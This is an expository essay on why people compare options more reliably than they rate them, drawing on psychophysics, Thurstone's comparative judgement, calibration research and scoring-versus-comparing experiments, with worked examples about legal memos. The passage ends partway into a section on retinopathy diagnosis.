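# Why people rank options more reliably than they rate them, and how to use this to elicit tacit expert knowledge

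## Comparisons, ratings and knowledge that cannot be put into words

People judge quality mainly by comparing one thing with another or by giving a single thing a number, and the same person is often much better at comparing. A senior lawyer can usually say at once which of two memos from junior colleagues is better. Marking one memo out of ten takes the same lawyer longer, and a 7 is hard to justify over a 6. When asked for the rule behind the 7, the lawyer may have no answer, or may give one, such as "it gets to the point", that is also true of many bad memos. The lawyer's judgement is still useful, so it matters which question we ask to elicit it.

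A *comparison*, or comparative judgement, is a decision about which of two or more items has more of some quality. In the usual form, an assessor looks at two pieces of work, reads a short question such as "The better writing?" and picks one. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) describes this method in schools and universities. A *rating*, or absolute judgement, is a number or grade on a scale for one item judged on its own. A *ranking* is a whole set of items in order. A judge can produce one directly, or a researcher can build one from many comparisons. The comparisons sometimes run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A), and the researcher then needs a statistical model to put the items in order.

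A *rubric* is a written list of criteria with points for each, such as stating the client's question or getting the law right. It is an attempt to write down the rule that the lawyer could not state. Jones and Davies quote earlier researchers' objection that rubrics "attempt to capture the letter of a concept but risk losing the spirit". However, scoring with a rubric leaves a record that someone else can check, whereas a comparison records only the choice unless the assessor adds a comment.

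### What a ranking contains

Suppose the lawyer rates memo A an 8, memo B a 6 and memo C a 5. These ratings imply a ranking of A first, B second and C third.

Now suppose the lawyer gives only the ranking. Many sets of ratings fit it, such as 8, 6 and 5. Ratings of 10, 9 and 1 also fit, but they would mean that B is nearly as good as A and C is hopeless. Ratings of 3, 2 and 1 fit too, and they would mean that the firm should not send any of the three to a client.

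*Ordinal information* is about which item has more of some quality, and *cardinal information* includes how much more. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difference with a task in which people judge how relevant an image is to a search query. A score out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two images can take only two, so it is a single bit of information.

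But a ranking derived from ratings can be no finer than the rating scale. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts score sets of 50 Chinese paintings in whole numbers from 1 to 5. At least ten paintings in each set must therefore share a score, and the ratings don't rank those ten against each other.

Shah and colleagues reject the argument that ratings are always at least as informative as comparisons because sorting the ratings also gives a ranking. The argument would hold if people compared two things by privately rating each and checking which number was larger, but the researchers' experiments suggest that people do not work that way.

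### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how far judgements repeat. It can be measured between judges, by checking whether two partners agree on the same memos, or within one judge, by giving one partner the same memos again a month later. A partner may judge consistently from month to month but by a taste that nobody else in the firm shares, so reliability within one judge doesn't guarantee reliability between judges.

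Zhao and colleagues measured agreement between judges. Five experts for each of three categories of painting both rated and compared the same works, and the researchers turned each expert's ratings and comparisons into separate rankings. Kendall's *W*, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for the rankings from comparisons and 0.697 for the rankings from ratings.

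Experts can still disagree when they compare options. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), 105 researchers chose between research ideas generated by language models. When at least two of them judged the same pair, they agreed about overall quality 56.8% of the time. Chance agreement would be about 50%, though ties, which the study counted as half a vote for each side, make that baseline slightly inexact. *Ideation Arena* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This second figure suggests stronger agreement than the first, so the experts' agreement is probably best described as moderate.

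Whether disagreement between raters is a fault is debatable. *Reliability/Precision and Errors of Measurement* (2014), a chapter from the testing standards of the American Educational Research Association and its partners, treats differences between qualified raters as a source of error. That seems right for an exam, because a student's grade should not depend on who marked the script. It is less obviously right for expert judgement. Jones and Davies point out that experts marking the same essays value different things, such as coverage of the content or the development of an argument. Two of these experts can disagree about which essay is better without either being mistaken.

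*Validity* is how closely judgements track the quality in question. Agreement between judgements does not prove that they are valid. If two lines are equally long, but one has ordinary arrowheads on its ends and the other has arrowheads turned inside out, most people will judge the second line to be longer, and will do so again a week later. Their judgements are highly reliable but wrong. Since they are comparing the lines, the example also shows that comparison does not prevent errors that everyone shares.

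Professionals can have the same problem. *Illusory Correlation* (2021) describes a 1967 study in which the psychologists Chapman and Chapman asked clinicians which features of a patient's drawing of a person go with which symptoms. The study was the first in psychological assessment to demonstrate illusory correlation, the perception of a link that does not exist. A panel of clinicians who had all picked up the same false belief would agree closely with one another, as would a panel of partners who all mistook length for thoroughness.

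A researcher can check reliability by collecting more judgements, but checking validity takes independent evidence. Jones and Davies cite a case where students' mathematics grades predicted their scores from comparisons of their mathematical work and their English grades did not, which is some evidence that the assessors were not just rewarding good prose. Often no such evidence is available. The psychologist Louis Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that when nobody can measure the quality independently, there is no way to test whether a choice was correct. The proportions used in his theory of comparison (discussed below) are then "merely proportions of similar judgments".

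### Two meanings of calibration

*Calibration* is the match between a stated number and what the number should mean. Researchers use the word for two quite different matches.

One is the match between how a judge uses a scale and how other people use it, which we can call *scale calibration*. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer who never scores below 0.6 and a strict one who never scores above 0.4. If the lenient reviewer gets a weak paper and the strict reviewer gets a strong one, the weak paper receives the higher score. The mismatch can be more than a uniform shift up or down, so subtracting each reviewer's average would not always fix it. In another of their examples, one reviewer's 0.2 is equivalent to a second reviewer's 0.1, but the first reviewer's 0.3 is equivalent to the second's 0.9.

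Scale calibration is a serious problem for ratings, but ratings can still be more useful than the rankings they imply. Wang and Shah prove that, as long as each reviewer's scores rise with quality, a suitable randomised rule can get more out of the scores than any method that uses only the ranking. Their result contradicts the conclusion of many researchers that only the order of the scores is worth keeping when nobody knows how the judges differ.

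The other match, *probability calibration*, is between stated probabilities and how often things happen. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) gives the standard definition. For example, someone is well calibrated if, in the long run, 80% of the statements to which they assign a probability of 0.8 turn out true. If only 70% do, the person is overconfident, and if 95% do, underconfident. A single statement can't show whether a judge is well calibrated, because a statement with a probability of 0.7 can still be false. But if a judge assigns 0.7 to 10,000 independent statements and only 25 are true, the judge is poorly calibrated.

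In the research that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, weather forecasters did well and most other people did badly, usually through overconfidence. When people gave a range that should have contained the true value of some quantity 98% of the time, the value fell outside it in 20 to 50% of cases. (They also mention that one author calls probability calibration "reliability", which is a trap for anyone reading across these fields.)

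Asking for comparisons removes the problem of scale calibration within a judgement, because the judge never has to choose a number, but it does little for probability calibration. Suppose a lawyer gives each case in one group a 90% chance of winning and each case in another group a 60% chance, and the firm then wins 70% of the first group and 50% of the second. The lawyer has ranked the groups correctly but is overconfident about both. Someone deciding whether to settle needs accurate probabilities, which can't be worked out from the ranking alone.

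### Knowing more than one can tell

The rule behind the 7, which the lawyer has trouble stating, is an example of *tacit knowledge*, meaning knowledge that shows in what a person does or chooses but that the person cannot fully state. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, who wrote that "we can know more than we can tell".

Polanyi's *Tacit Knowing* (1962) starts with skills. People who can ride a bicycle usually cannot explain how they keep their balance, and they can ride even with an entirely wrong idea of how they do it. Similarly, people recognise a familiar face in a crowd at a glance, but any description they give would fit many other people. Polanyi groups expert classification with these abilities. A medical student can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside,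 and a taxonomist needs years of practice to become expert at classifying new insect specimens.

Polanyi also cites a laboratory experiment in which people saw nonsense syllables, some of which came with an electric shock. They soon began to anticipate the shock at the right syllables, but could not correctly identify those syllables when asked.

Polanyi's explanation is that a person attends to the whole (the face, the diagnosis) and only relies on the parts. Attending to the parts interrupts the process of combining them, just as a batsman misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead of the ball. On this account, the lawyer attends to whether the memo would serve the client and relies on dozens of its small features to judge that. When asked for the rule, the lawyer has to stop judging the memo, which they are good at, and describe those features instead.

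The ingredients can still be studied. Polanyi accepts that studies of movement can identify some of the acts that make up a skill, and that switching attention to the particulars makes knowledge less tacit. Someone may be able to say after careful study what they cannot say today, so "tacit" is better read as a matter of degree.

The most obvious reason to elicit such knowledge is that experts leave. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026), a proposal for preserving engineers' know-how in the energy industry, cites an estimate that up to half of the experienced staff at major oil and gas companies may retire within a decade. Cervera argues that manuals and standard procedures hold only the explicit part of what these people know. A firm might also want to teach a senior partner's judgement to new lawyers, or apply it to far more memos than the partner has time to read. Zhao and colleagues collected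 their experts' judgements partly as a standard for testing computer models that score paintings.

Cervera proposes to capture the knowledge by interviewing experts and having them think aloud while they work, but concedes that experts who are poor at putting things into words may contribute less. Comparisons require experts only to use their skill and leave the explaining to someone else, which is why Jones and Davies associate the method with a "know it when you see it" view of expertise. However, a prejudice that an expert can't put into words looks the same as skill from outside, and the clinicians in the 1967 study presumably felt confident that they recognized what they were looking for.

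### Thurstone's account of a comparison

Most work on comparisons is based on a theory from Thurstone's 1927 paper, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, which considers how someone judges which of two handwriting specimens is better. Thurstone supposed that each specimen produces an impression in the judge, without guessing whether the impression was mental, neural or chemical. This impression varies around a most common value, so the same specimen looks a little better on some occasions and a little worse on others. When comparing two specimens, the judge picks the one that makes the better impression on that occasion.

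Memo A might usually strike the lawyer as a 70 on some inner scale and memo B as a 65, with each impression varying by several points either way. The lawyer picks A most of the time, but occasionally A seems like a 64 and B like a 68, and the lawyer picks B. Thurstone notes in a companion paper, *Psychophysical Analysis*, that the judge may make such a reversed choice with confidence. Impressions also vary more for some items than for others. One of Thurstone's examples is handwriting that is beautiful but unusual, or in a foreign script, where judges may be reacting to something other than the writing.

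These reversals make it possible to estimate how far apart two memos are in quality, which neither a single comparison nor a ranking alone can do. If A beats B in 55 comparisons out of 100, the two are probably close together, and if A wins 95, they are far apart. A judge who never reversed a choice would reveal only the order. The distances are measured in units of the judge's own variability and have no natural zero, so they do not show whether either memo is good.

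In practice, a lawyer would remember the memos long before the hundredth comparison. Thurstone avoided this problem by having many judges compare each pair once and treating the spread in their judgments like the spread in one person's repeated judgments. He thought this was safe enough unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group, as they would in a firm where half the partners prize brevity and the other half completeness.

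Thurstone's law of comparative judgement starts from the fact that the same person, shown the same pair again, may choose differently, and it relates these inconsistent comparisons to a scale. Later writers often also credit Thurstone with the claim that people are more consistent when they compare than when they rate. Jones and Davies, for instance, attribute this claim to the law and give the example of weights, where people's estimates of how heavy one object is vary but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. The claim may well be true, but it needs separate evidence because the law does not deal with ratings.

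## Why comparing two things is easier than putting a number on one

The oldest evidence that people compare better than they rate comes from experiments on simple sensations such as pitch and loudness. Unlike in studies of essays or legal memos, the experimenter knows the right answer. In an *absolute identification* task, the items differ in only one respect and are numbered in order, such as ten tones numbered by loudness. The listener hears one tone at a time and gives its number. Like someone rating a memo, the listener must turn a single impression into a number without another item to compare it with.

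In *Relativity in Human Judgment*, Laming (2025) describes a classic 1952 experiment by the psychologist Irwin Pollack. Pollack played a pure tone for two and a half seconds, asked listeners for the number assigned to it, gave the correct answer, and played another tone about 25 seconds later. The tones lay between 100 and 8,000 hertz, a range of more than six octaves. Listeners made no mistakes with sets of two, three or four tones, but began to make them with five. Even with 14 tones, they did no better overall than someone who could identify about five perfectly.

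Yet Laming estimates that the same range contains about 2,000 just noticeable differences. A just noticeable difference is a gap between two tones large enough that a listener who hears both can tell them apart 75% of the time.

### Measuring the limit in bits

Researchers measure performance on this task in *bits* of transmitted information, which represent how much the listener's answers narrow down which tone was played. Perfect identification of two equally likely tones transmits one bit, of four tones two bits, and of eight tones three bits. Raising 2 to the number of bits gives the equivalent number of perfectly identified tones, so a score of 2.3 bits is equivalent to about 4.9 tones. A listener who scores 2.3 bits on a set of ten tones will usually confuse neighbouring tones across much of the range, but the answers narrow down the possibilities about as much as perfect identification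 of five tones would.

*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) collects the limits other researchers found for many kinds of sensation. The table gives some of them, with the equivalent number of levels.

| Quality | Limit in bits | Equivalent number of levels |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of a smell | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Saltiness | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| Pitch | 1.6 to 2.3 | 3.0 to 4.9 |
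| Loudness | 1.9 to 2.2 | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Length of a line | 2.4 to 3.0 | 5.3 to 8.0 |
| Hue | 3.1 to 3.5 | 8.6 to 11.3 |
| Angle of a line | 2.8 to 4.5 | 7.0 to 22.6 |

Laming suggests that people do better with hue and angle because these have natural reference points. A viewer can judge a sloping line against the vertical and the horizontal. Pollack also tried giving listeners a reference by playing a tone and telling them it was number 3. If the next tone was number 3 again, accuracy rose to the equivalent of 10.6 levels, but it did not improve for the neighbouring tones.

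Hearing does not seem to be the limit. If it were, spacing the tones further apart should keep improving performance. In a 1972 experiment by Braida and Durlach, the step between neighbouring tones in a set of ten ranged from 0.25 to 6 decibels. Performance improved as the step grew, but soon levelled off at about two bits. Stewart and colleagues also cite a study in which people could tell two neighbouring items apart almost perfectly when these were the only two in the set, but often misidentified them in a larger set.

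*Absolute Judgments Are Relative* (Lockhead, 2004) describes an experiment in which listeners identified tones from a set of three. Two of the tones stayed the same, while the experimenters made the third more and more different in loudness. As the difference grew, listeners' answers to the two fixed tones became more variable, even though those tones should have been easier to identify because there was less to confuse them with.

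People may be able to use more than five points on a rating scale when they rate things like memos, which vary in many more ways than tones do. Pollack's listeners could identify more than five tones when the tones varied in loudness as well as pitch, though fewer than the 25 that five levels of each would allow.

The contrast between five levels and 2,000 steps also slightly overstates the advantage of comparison. Comparing is easier partly because each answer conveys less information. A choice between two items can convey at most one bit, while a listener who names a tone transmits 2.3 bits.

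### How the answers go wrong

Mistakes in absolute identification follow two regular patterns. One is the *edge effect*, in which people identify the smallest and largest items in a set better than those in the middle. This is partly because there is less room for error at the ends. Someone who badly underestimates the quietest tone will still call it number 1, whereas someone who underestimates tone number 5 may call it 4 or 3. The effect grows as the set gets larger and persists even after long practice.

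The other pattern is that people answer as if the current item were closer to the previous one than it really is, so they tend to underestimate a loud tone that follows a quiet one. Items from two or more trials back have a smaller effect in the opposite direction. Stewart and colleagues know of no absolute identification experiment without strong order effects. In one version of the task, the experimenters presented no items and asked people to guess the numbers. The guesses still tended towards the number people had just been told was the correct answer to the previous trial.

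If people judge memos as they judge tones, a good memo will get a lower mark when it follows a poor one, and the lawyer marking them will not notice. Laming thinks exam markers and doctors who screen long series of scans face the same problem, but warns that results from tones may not carry over to exam scripts. This is hard to check because nobody knows a script's true mark.

A finer scale might strengthen the pull of the previous answer, but the evidence is mixed. *Belief updating in decision-variable space* notes that this pull tended to grow with the number of possible answers in absolute identification experiments. However, the experiments with more possible answers also had more items. The one study that varied the two separately found no significant effect of the number of answers.

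### What people compare a single item with

Psychologists disagree about how people identify a tone played on its own. In most theories, people compare it with something in long-term memory. This might be a copy of each tone with its number attached, the two ends of the range, or a set of boundaries, such as the loudness above which a tone counts as a 7.

Stewart and colleagues propose instead that people compare each item with the one before. In their *relative judgement model*, a listener remembers the correct number of the last tone, judges the jump from that tone to the new one, and adds the two. In an example from *Absolute Identification Is Relative* (Stewart, 2007), the last tone was number 4 and the new one seems three steps louder, so the listener answers 7 without needing a lasting memory of how loud a 7 is.

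The model explains the limit by placing the noise in the step where the listener converts the jump into a number. Spacing the tones further apart makes the jumps easier to hear but leaves the conversion just as noisy.

It explains the influence of earlier items by assuming that the listener partly confuses the current jump with previous ones. Suppose the tones are 8, 4 and 7, and a tenth of the previous jump is added to the current one. The previous jump was −4 and the current one is +3, so the listener perceives a jump of 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. Adding this to 4 gives 6.6 instead of 7, which is too close to the 4 and too far from the 8. The same assumption therefore explains both the pull towards the last item and the push away from the one before it, which have been hard to explain together using theories based on stored magnitudes.

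An experiment by Stewart and Chater supports the relative account. People identified eight levels of loudness, each of which could be played as a pure tone or a hiss. When the type of sound changed from one item to the next, the previous item had less influence on their answers, and they were less accurate. This is what one would expect if they were comparing each sound with the previous one and the change made the comparison harder. If the previous item only biased an absolute judgement, they should have been more accurate when it had less influence.

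However, people do seem to remember something about absolute magnitudes. When experiments changed the loudness of the whole set of sounds from one day to the next, people's answers leaned towards the previous day's numbering. Stewart and colleagues concede that denying long-term memory for magnitudes altogether "may well be too strong". Their main claim is that people do not use such memories for this task, perhaps because the memories are too vague.

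Brown, Marley and Lacouture (2007), in *Is absolute identification always relative?*, accept that the model predicts most of the classic findings about people's answers, though not how long the answers take. They object that people are especially accurate after the largest jumps, where the model predicts more noise. Stewart found the same pattern in data from four laboratories. When fitted better to the individual answers, the model reproduced the pattern but underestimated its size. It did better still when it allowed for people sometimes comparing an item with the one two places back. As Stewart acknowledges, a model that allowed comparison with any earlier item would in effect have long-term memory for magnitudes, so the two kinds of theory may be the ends of one continuum.

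Guest, Adelman and Kent (2016), in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult*, tested the idea more directly by asking people to judge the jumps themselves. In their first experiment, students identified eight lines of different lengths in the usual way. The same students also did a matching task that imitates a search through stored examples. They saw all eight lines in a circle around a target line and had to find the one that matched it. Both tasks produced an edge effect and similar confusions between neighbouring lines, although the shapes of the edge effects differed significantly.

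In the second experiment, 16 other students saw one line at a time and reported how many sizes, from 0 to 7, separated it from the line before. When the same line appeared twice in a row, they correctly answered 0 only 35% of the time, and for large jumps they did no better than chance (12.5%). The researchers then added each reported jump to the previous line's true number to see which line the student would have named by this method. These implied answers were much less accurate than the answers students gave in the first experiment, and they showed no edge effect. Guest and colleagues conclude that people rarely, if ever, identify items by judging jumps.

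They also point out some weaknesses in the test. The comparison in Stewart's model may be unconscious, in which case asking people to report it may not measure the same process. The feedback was also different, because the students learnt the true size of each jump but not which line they had just seen. Another limitation matters more for anyone collecting expert comparisons. The experiment suggests that it is hard to judge how much two lines differ in length, but it did not test whether the students could say which was longer, because they reported the size of each jump without its direction.

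Laming (2023), in *Autocorrelation in category judgement*, accepts that the students' results may count against Stewart's model, which requires people to judge the size of a jump accurately. But Laming holds that people still judge each item against the last one. On this view, they perceive only whether the item is greater, less or about the same, and their sense of the size of the difference becomes more uncertain as it grows.

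The evidence comes from four listeners who each judged 3,000 tones in each of three versions of the task. In one version, they numbered ten levels of loudness without learning the correct answers. When the same tone was played twice in a row, their two responses had an average correlation of 0.52 to 0.74, depending on the listener. An answer that was too high the first time therefore tended to be too high again, as if the listener had carried the error over. The correlation was much lower when the two tones differed greatly in loudness. If people could judge the size of a difference exactly, they would carry over the full error however large the difference was. But four listeners is a small sample, and they differed enough from one another that Laming advises caution about generalizing the results.

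Both sides of the disagreement accept that the limit is real and that people do much better when they can compare two items directly. *A sequential model of two-choice intensity identification* (Johansson and Ulrich, 2025) describes the limit as true of every sense studied, and contrasts the handful of levels people can identify with the potentially hundreds they can tell apart. Both sides also accept that earlier items affect the answer. A leading rival to Stewart's model relies on memory for the ends of the range, but even it fitted one set of data only by assuming that people used the previous item as a reference on 62.5% of trials. So a person who rates one thing "on its own" is probably comparing it with something, and the person asking for the rating doesn't know what.

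### How a side-by-side comparison removes noise

There is also a statistical reason to expect comparisons to be more reliable, and it applies to memos as much as to tones. Suppose that each memo has a *latent value*, a quality that nobody can observe directly but that a model can infer from judgements. A rating of memo A is then the sum of three parts:

rating of A = latent value of A + impression error + scale-use noise

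The *impression error* is how much better or worse the memo happens to seem to the reader than it is, as in Thurstone's theory. *Scale-use noise* comes from turning that impression into a number. Partners may differ in leniency, as Wang and Shah's reviewers did, and the same partner may rate more generously after lunch or, if the experiments on tones are a guide, after reading a good memo.

Subtracting the rating of B from the rating of A gives three differences:

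difference in ratings = difference in latent values + difference in impression errors + difference in scale-use noise

In a side-by-side comparison, the lawyer only decides which memo makes the better impression. Any generosity or strictness applies equally to both memos, so it cancels out. Errors in the impressions remain, because A may still happen to look worse than it is.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 unit of latent value. Each impression has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5, and each rating also has its own shift with a standard deviation of 1. The errors and shifts are all independent.

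- When the lawyer compares the memos, only the impression errors matter. The variance of their difference is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, so its standard deviation is about 0.71. The true gap of 1 is 1.41 standard deviations, and the lawyer picks A 92% of the time.
- When the lawyer rates the memos separately, each rating has a variance of 0.5² + 1² = 1.25. The variance of the difference is 2.5 and its standard deviation about 1.58. The gap is now only 0.63 standard deviations, and A gets the higher rating 74% of the time.

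Without the scale shifts, both methods would put the pair in the right order 92% of the time, so in this model the whole advantage of comparing comes from those shifts. The next table shows how the advantage changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Correct order by comparing | Correct order by rating |
|---|---|---|
| Impression error 0.5, independent shifts of 1 | 92% | 74% |
| Impression error 0.5, no shifts | 92% | 92% |
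| Impression error 0.5, shifts of 1 with a correlation of 0.9 | 92% | 88% |
| Impression error 2, independent shifts of 1 | 64% | 62% |

The third row might represent one partner who rates both memos in the same sitting. If the partner is lenient that day, the leniency applies to both memos, so most of the shift cancels even though the partner never compared them directly. Comparing helps most when the two ratings come from different people or different days. If each person's leniency is constant, a statistical correction to the ratings can do much the same.

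In the fourth row, the lawyer is unsure about the memos themselves. Comparing them helps very little, because most of the noise is in the lawyer's impressions, and seeing two pieces of work together won't teach an expert to tell good from bad.

Averaging more ratings can also make rating as reliable as comparison. With the original figures, averaging five independent ratings of each memo reduces the variance of the difference from 2.5 to 0.5, the same as for one comparison. It therefore takes ten ratings to order this pair as reliably as a single comparison does. When there are many memos, rating takes fewer ratings per pair than this suggests, because the five ratings of A also help to rank it against every other memo.

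The calculation assumes, in line with Shah and colleagues' experiments, that people do not compare two memos by marking each one in their heads. If they did, each mark could have its own shift, and the shifts would not cancel. The calculation also assumes that a memo's latent value is the same whether the lawyer reads it alone or beside another. Research on how people value things gives reasons to doubt this second assumption.

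### When the other option changes the judgement

Prices clearly show the difference between order and level. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), the economists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students about six products, including a computer keyboard and two bottles of wine. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they named the most they would pay. Students with digits in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered about $16.

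Although the irrelevant digits changed how much students offered, over 95% of the students still offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for a highly rated wine than for an ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this *coherent arbitrariness*: people's prices are sensible relative to one another, but their overall level is arbitrary. In the model above, the digits shift a student's scale by about the same amount for every product. The order within each student's list survives, but a student with high digits may offer more for the trackball than another student offers for the keyboard.

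The experiment is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In both of these pairs, one product was clearly better, so it was easy to rank them correctly. Later work by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found that arbitrary numbers had only a very weak effect on what people would pay for common goods, so these amounts may be less arbitrary than the original result implies.

How people remember an option can also depend on what they happened to see it with. *The Effect of Relative Encoding on Memory-Based Judgments* reports three studies in which people judged options they had seen earlier. Their judgements depended on how each option had ranked in the group where they first saw it, not on its absolute quality, and they didn't adjust for the different group they were now considering. A lawyer may therefore remember a memo as excellent only because it was the best of a poor batch.

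Comparing options can reveal an order that numerical ratings obscure, but it can also change the order. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), the psychologist Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and was like new. The other had 20,000 entries but a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for the intact one ($24) than for the torn one ($20). People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

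Hsee calls the two situations *separate evaluation* and *joint evaluation*, and explains the reversal by how easy each feature is to assess. Anyone can see that a torn cover is bad, but few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, so they give that number little weight when they see one dictionary alone. When they see both dictionaries, they can compare the numbers of entries and give them more weight.

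Noise in how people use the scale cannot explain this result, because random shifts would make the average preference for one dictionary harder to detect but would not reverse it. People weighted the same features differently in the two formats, so the latent value itself had changed. The calculation in the previous section does not show which format is closer to the truth.

With the dictionaries, joint evaluation seems better, because a buyer who needs to look up terms should care more about the entries than the cover. Seeing a second option may help an expert less, since a music librarian would already know whether 10,000 entries is a lot. But joint evaluation can also mislead. Hsee and Jiao Zhang argued in *Distinction Bias* (2004) that people who compare options side by side overestimate how much small differences will matter once they have only one of them. The difference between two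 televisions may be obvious in a shop but matter little at home, where the buyer sees only one.

Comparing two things can change a judgement as well as make it more consistent. A law firm that has its partners choose between pairs of memos may get more consistent judgements, but the partners may favour whatever is easiest to compare side by side, such as the number of cases cited. That difference may matter less to the client, who will read only one of the memos.

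## Experiments that tested comparing against scoring

Experiments with tones can only suggest how people will judge essays or legal memos. Several research groups have tested this more directly by having people compare and score the same material. It is hard to tell which method produces better judgements, because there is rarely a known correct answer to check them against.

### Questions with known answers

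Shah and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their experiments by asking about facts. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs, and paid them 20 cents a task. They randomly split the 100 workers in each of the seven experiments between two versions of the same questions. In the scoring version, workers typed a number for each item, such as the distance between two American cities or the share of a box that a circle filled. In the comparing version, workers saw two items and picked the one with the larger number.

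To compare the two versions fairly, the researchers turned each worker's scores into choices. If a worker guessed 900 miles in one question and 700 in the next, that counted as choosing the first. Two equal scores counted as half an error.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
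| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of images to a search | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Taglines and image relevance have no right answer, so for those two tasks "error" means how often workers disagreed with one another.

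Comparing beat scoring on all seven tasks, but the margin varied widely. Workers who scored city distances put them in the wrong order 46% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The two-point gap for taglines could easily be chance, since each version had only about 50 workers.

These results suggest that people do not compare two things by privately scoring each one. If they did, sorting the scores should have given at least as good an order as comparing did. Someone who sees two circles side by side can look at which is bigger, whereas someone who scores them has to make two estimates, each with its own error.

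Differences in leniency between workers cannot explain the gap, because the researchers only compared scores from the same worker. A worker who overestimates every distance by half still ranks them correctly. The extra errors must come from something that changes from one answer to the next.

The times are weaker evidence. Each comparison covers two items, so the workers who compared may have given only about half as many answers. If so, comparing was clearly quicker per answer only for spelling mistakes and city distances. Workers earning 20 cents a task also had good reason to rush, and they may have been more tempted to type random numbers than to pick randomly between two pictures.

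### How low the noise has to be

A choice contains less information than a score, so it may not be more useful even when it is more accurate. Shah and colleagues therefore also asked which method better estimates the items' latent values from the same number of answers.

Their theorem assumes *d* items and a large number of answers, *n*. People either score every item equally often or compare every possible pair equally often. A score is the item's latent value plus random noise with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison depends on the difference between two latent values plus random noise with standard deviation σ_o. (The letters stand for cardinal and ordinal.) The theorem is about the *minimax risk*, which is the lowest average squared error that any method of estimation can guarantee in the worst case. For each item:

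risk from scoring = σ_c² × d/n

0.0008κ × σ_o² × d/n ≤ risk from comparing ≤ (5/κ²) × σ_o² × d/n

Here κ = p(1 − p), where p is the probability that an item at the very top of the possible range beats one at the very bottom.

Both risks depend on d/n in the same way, so collecting more answers or adding more items does not change which method is better. Comparing gives the better estimate only if its noise, σ_o, is low enough relative to the noise in scoring, σ_c, to make up for the fact that a comparison carries less information than a score.

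The theorem does not show where the threshold lies, because its bounds are very far apart. κ is at most 1/4, so even in the best case the theorem guarantees a win for comparing only if scores are about nine times as noisy as comparisons, and a win for scoring only if scores have less than a seventieth of the noise of comparisons. Most real cases must fall in between.

For items that are close in quality, a standard large-sample calculation gives a more precise estimate. The risk from comparing is about 0.79 × σ_o² × d/n, which is lower than the risk from scoring if σ_o is less than about 1.13 times σ_c.

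If people privately scored both options whenever they compared them, every comparison would contain the noise of two scores. σ_o would be about 1.41 times σ_c, and people would have to make 57% more comparisons than ratings to get equally good estimates. In the earlier example of the lawyer whose scale shifts from one memo to the next, σ_o is 0.71 and σ_c is 1.12. For memos of similar quality, comparing gives about a third of the squared error of rating for the same number of answers, although the lawyer has to read two memos for each comparison.

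But less noise can also make comparisons less informative. If one memo is so much better than another that it wins every time, further comparisons add no information about how much better it is. The theorem reflects this, since κ shrinks and the upper bound grows as the items spread out relative to the noise.

The researchers then tested the idea on three of their tasks. They repeatedly drew five workers at random from each version of a task, comparison or scoring, and estimated the true values from their answers. For city distances, the average squared error was 0.168 with comparisons and 0.330 with scores. For spelling mistakes, where comparing had reduced errors only slightly, the error was lower with scores (0.350 against 0.358), but the difference was much smaller than the variation between draws. Comparisons produced a more accurate order on all three tasks.

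This test gave the comparisons some help, because the researchers stretched each set of estimates to cover the same range as the true values before measuring the errors. Someone with only comparisons would have to learn that range from another source.

### Judgements without an answer key

Shah and colleagues recommend trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one. A law firm can't do this with memos, because nobody knows a memo's true score. It might instead look for an outside measure that good judgements should predict.

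In *Is It All Relative?* (2011), the psychologists Goffin and Olson reviewed research of this kind on judgements of people, such as ratings of employees' performance or of other people's traits. They contrasted absolute ratings with comparative ratings, which place the person relative to others, for example by estimating what percentage of their colleagues they outperform. They found evidence that comparative ratings were more valid, although researchers in these fields almost always used absolute ones. This supports giving judges an explicit reference group, but it is only indirect evidence for choosing between pairs, since a comparative rating can still be a number.

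It is also unclear what people do when they make a comparative rating. Carver, Goffin and Factor (2019), in *Relative and Absolute Self-Ratings of Work Performance*, asked people to describe their thoughts as they rated their own work. People described two steps for relative ratings, first evaluating their performance and then comparing it with a reference group, but only one step for absolute ratings. The two-step process sounds like the private scoring that the experiments with online workers seem to rule out. But the initial evaluation may not have been a number, and people often describe their own thinking inaccurately.

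When researchers have no outside measure to check judgments against, they usually rely on agreement between judges. One example is the diagnosis of retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the blood vessels in the eyes of babies born too early. Doctors look for *plus disease*, a marked widening and twisting of these vessels, and classify each eye as normal, pre-plus or plus.

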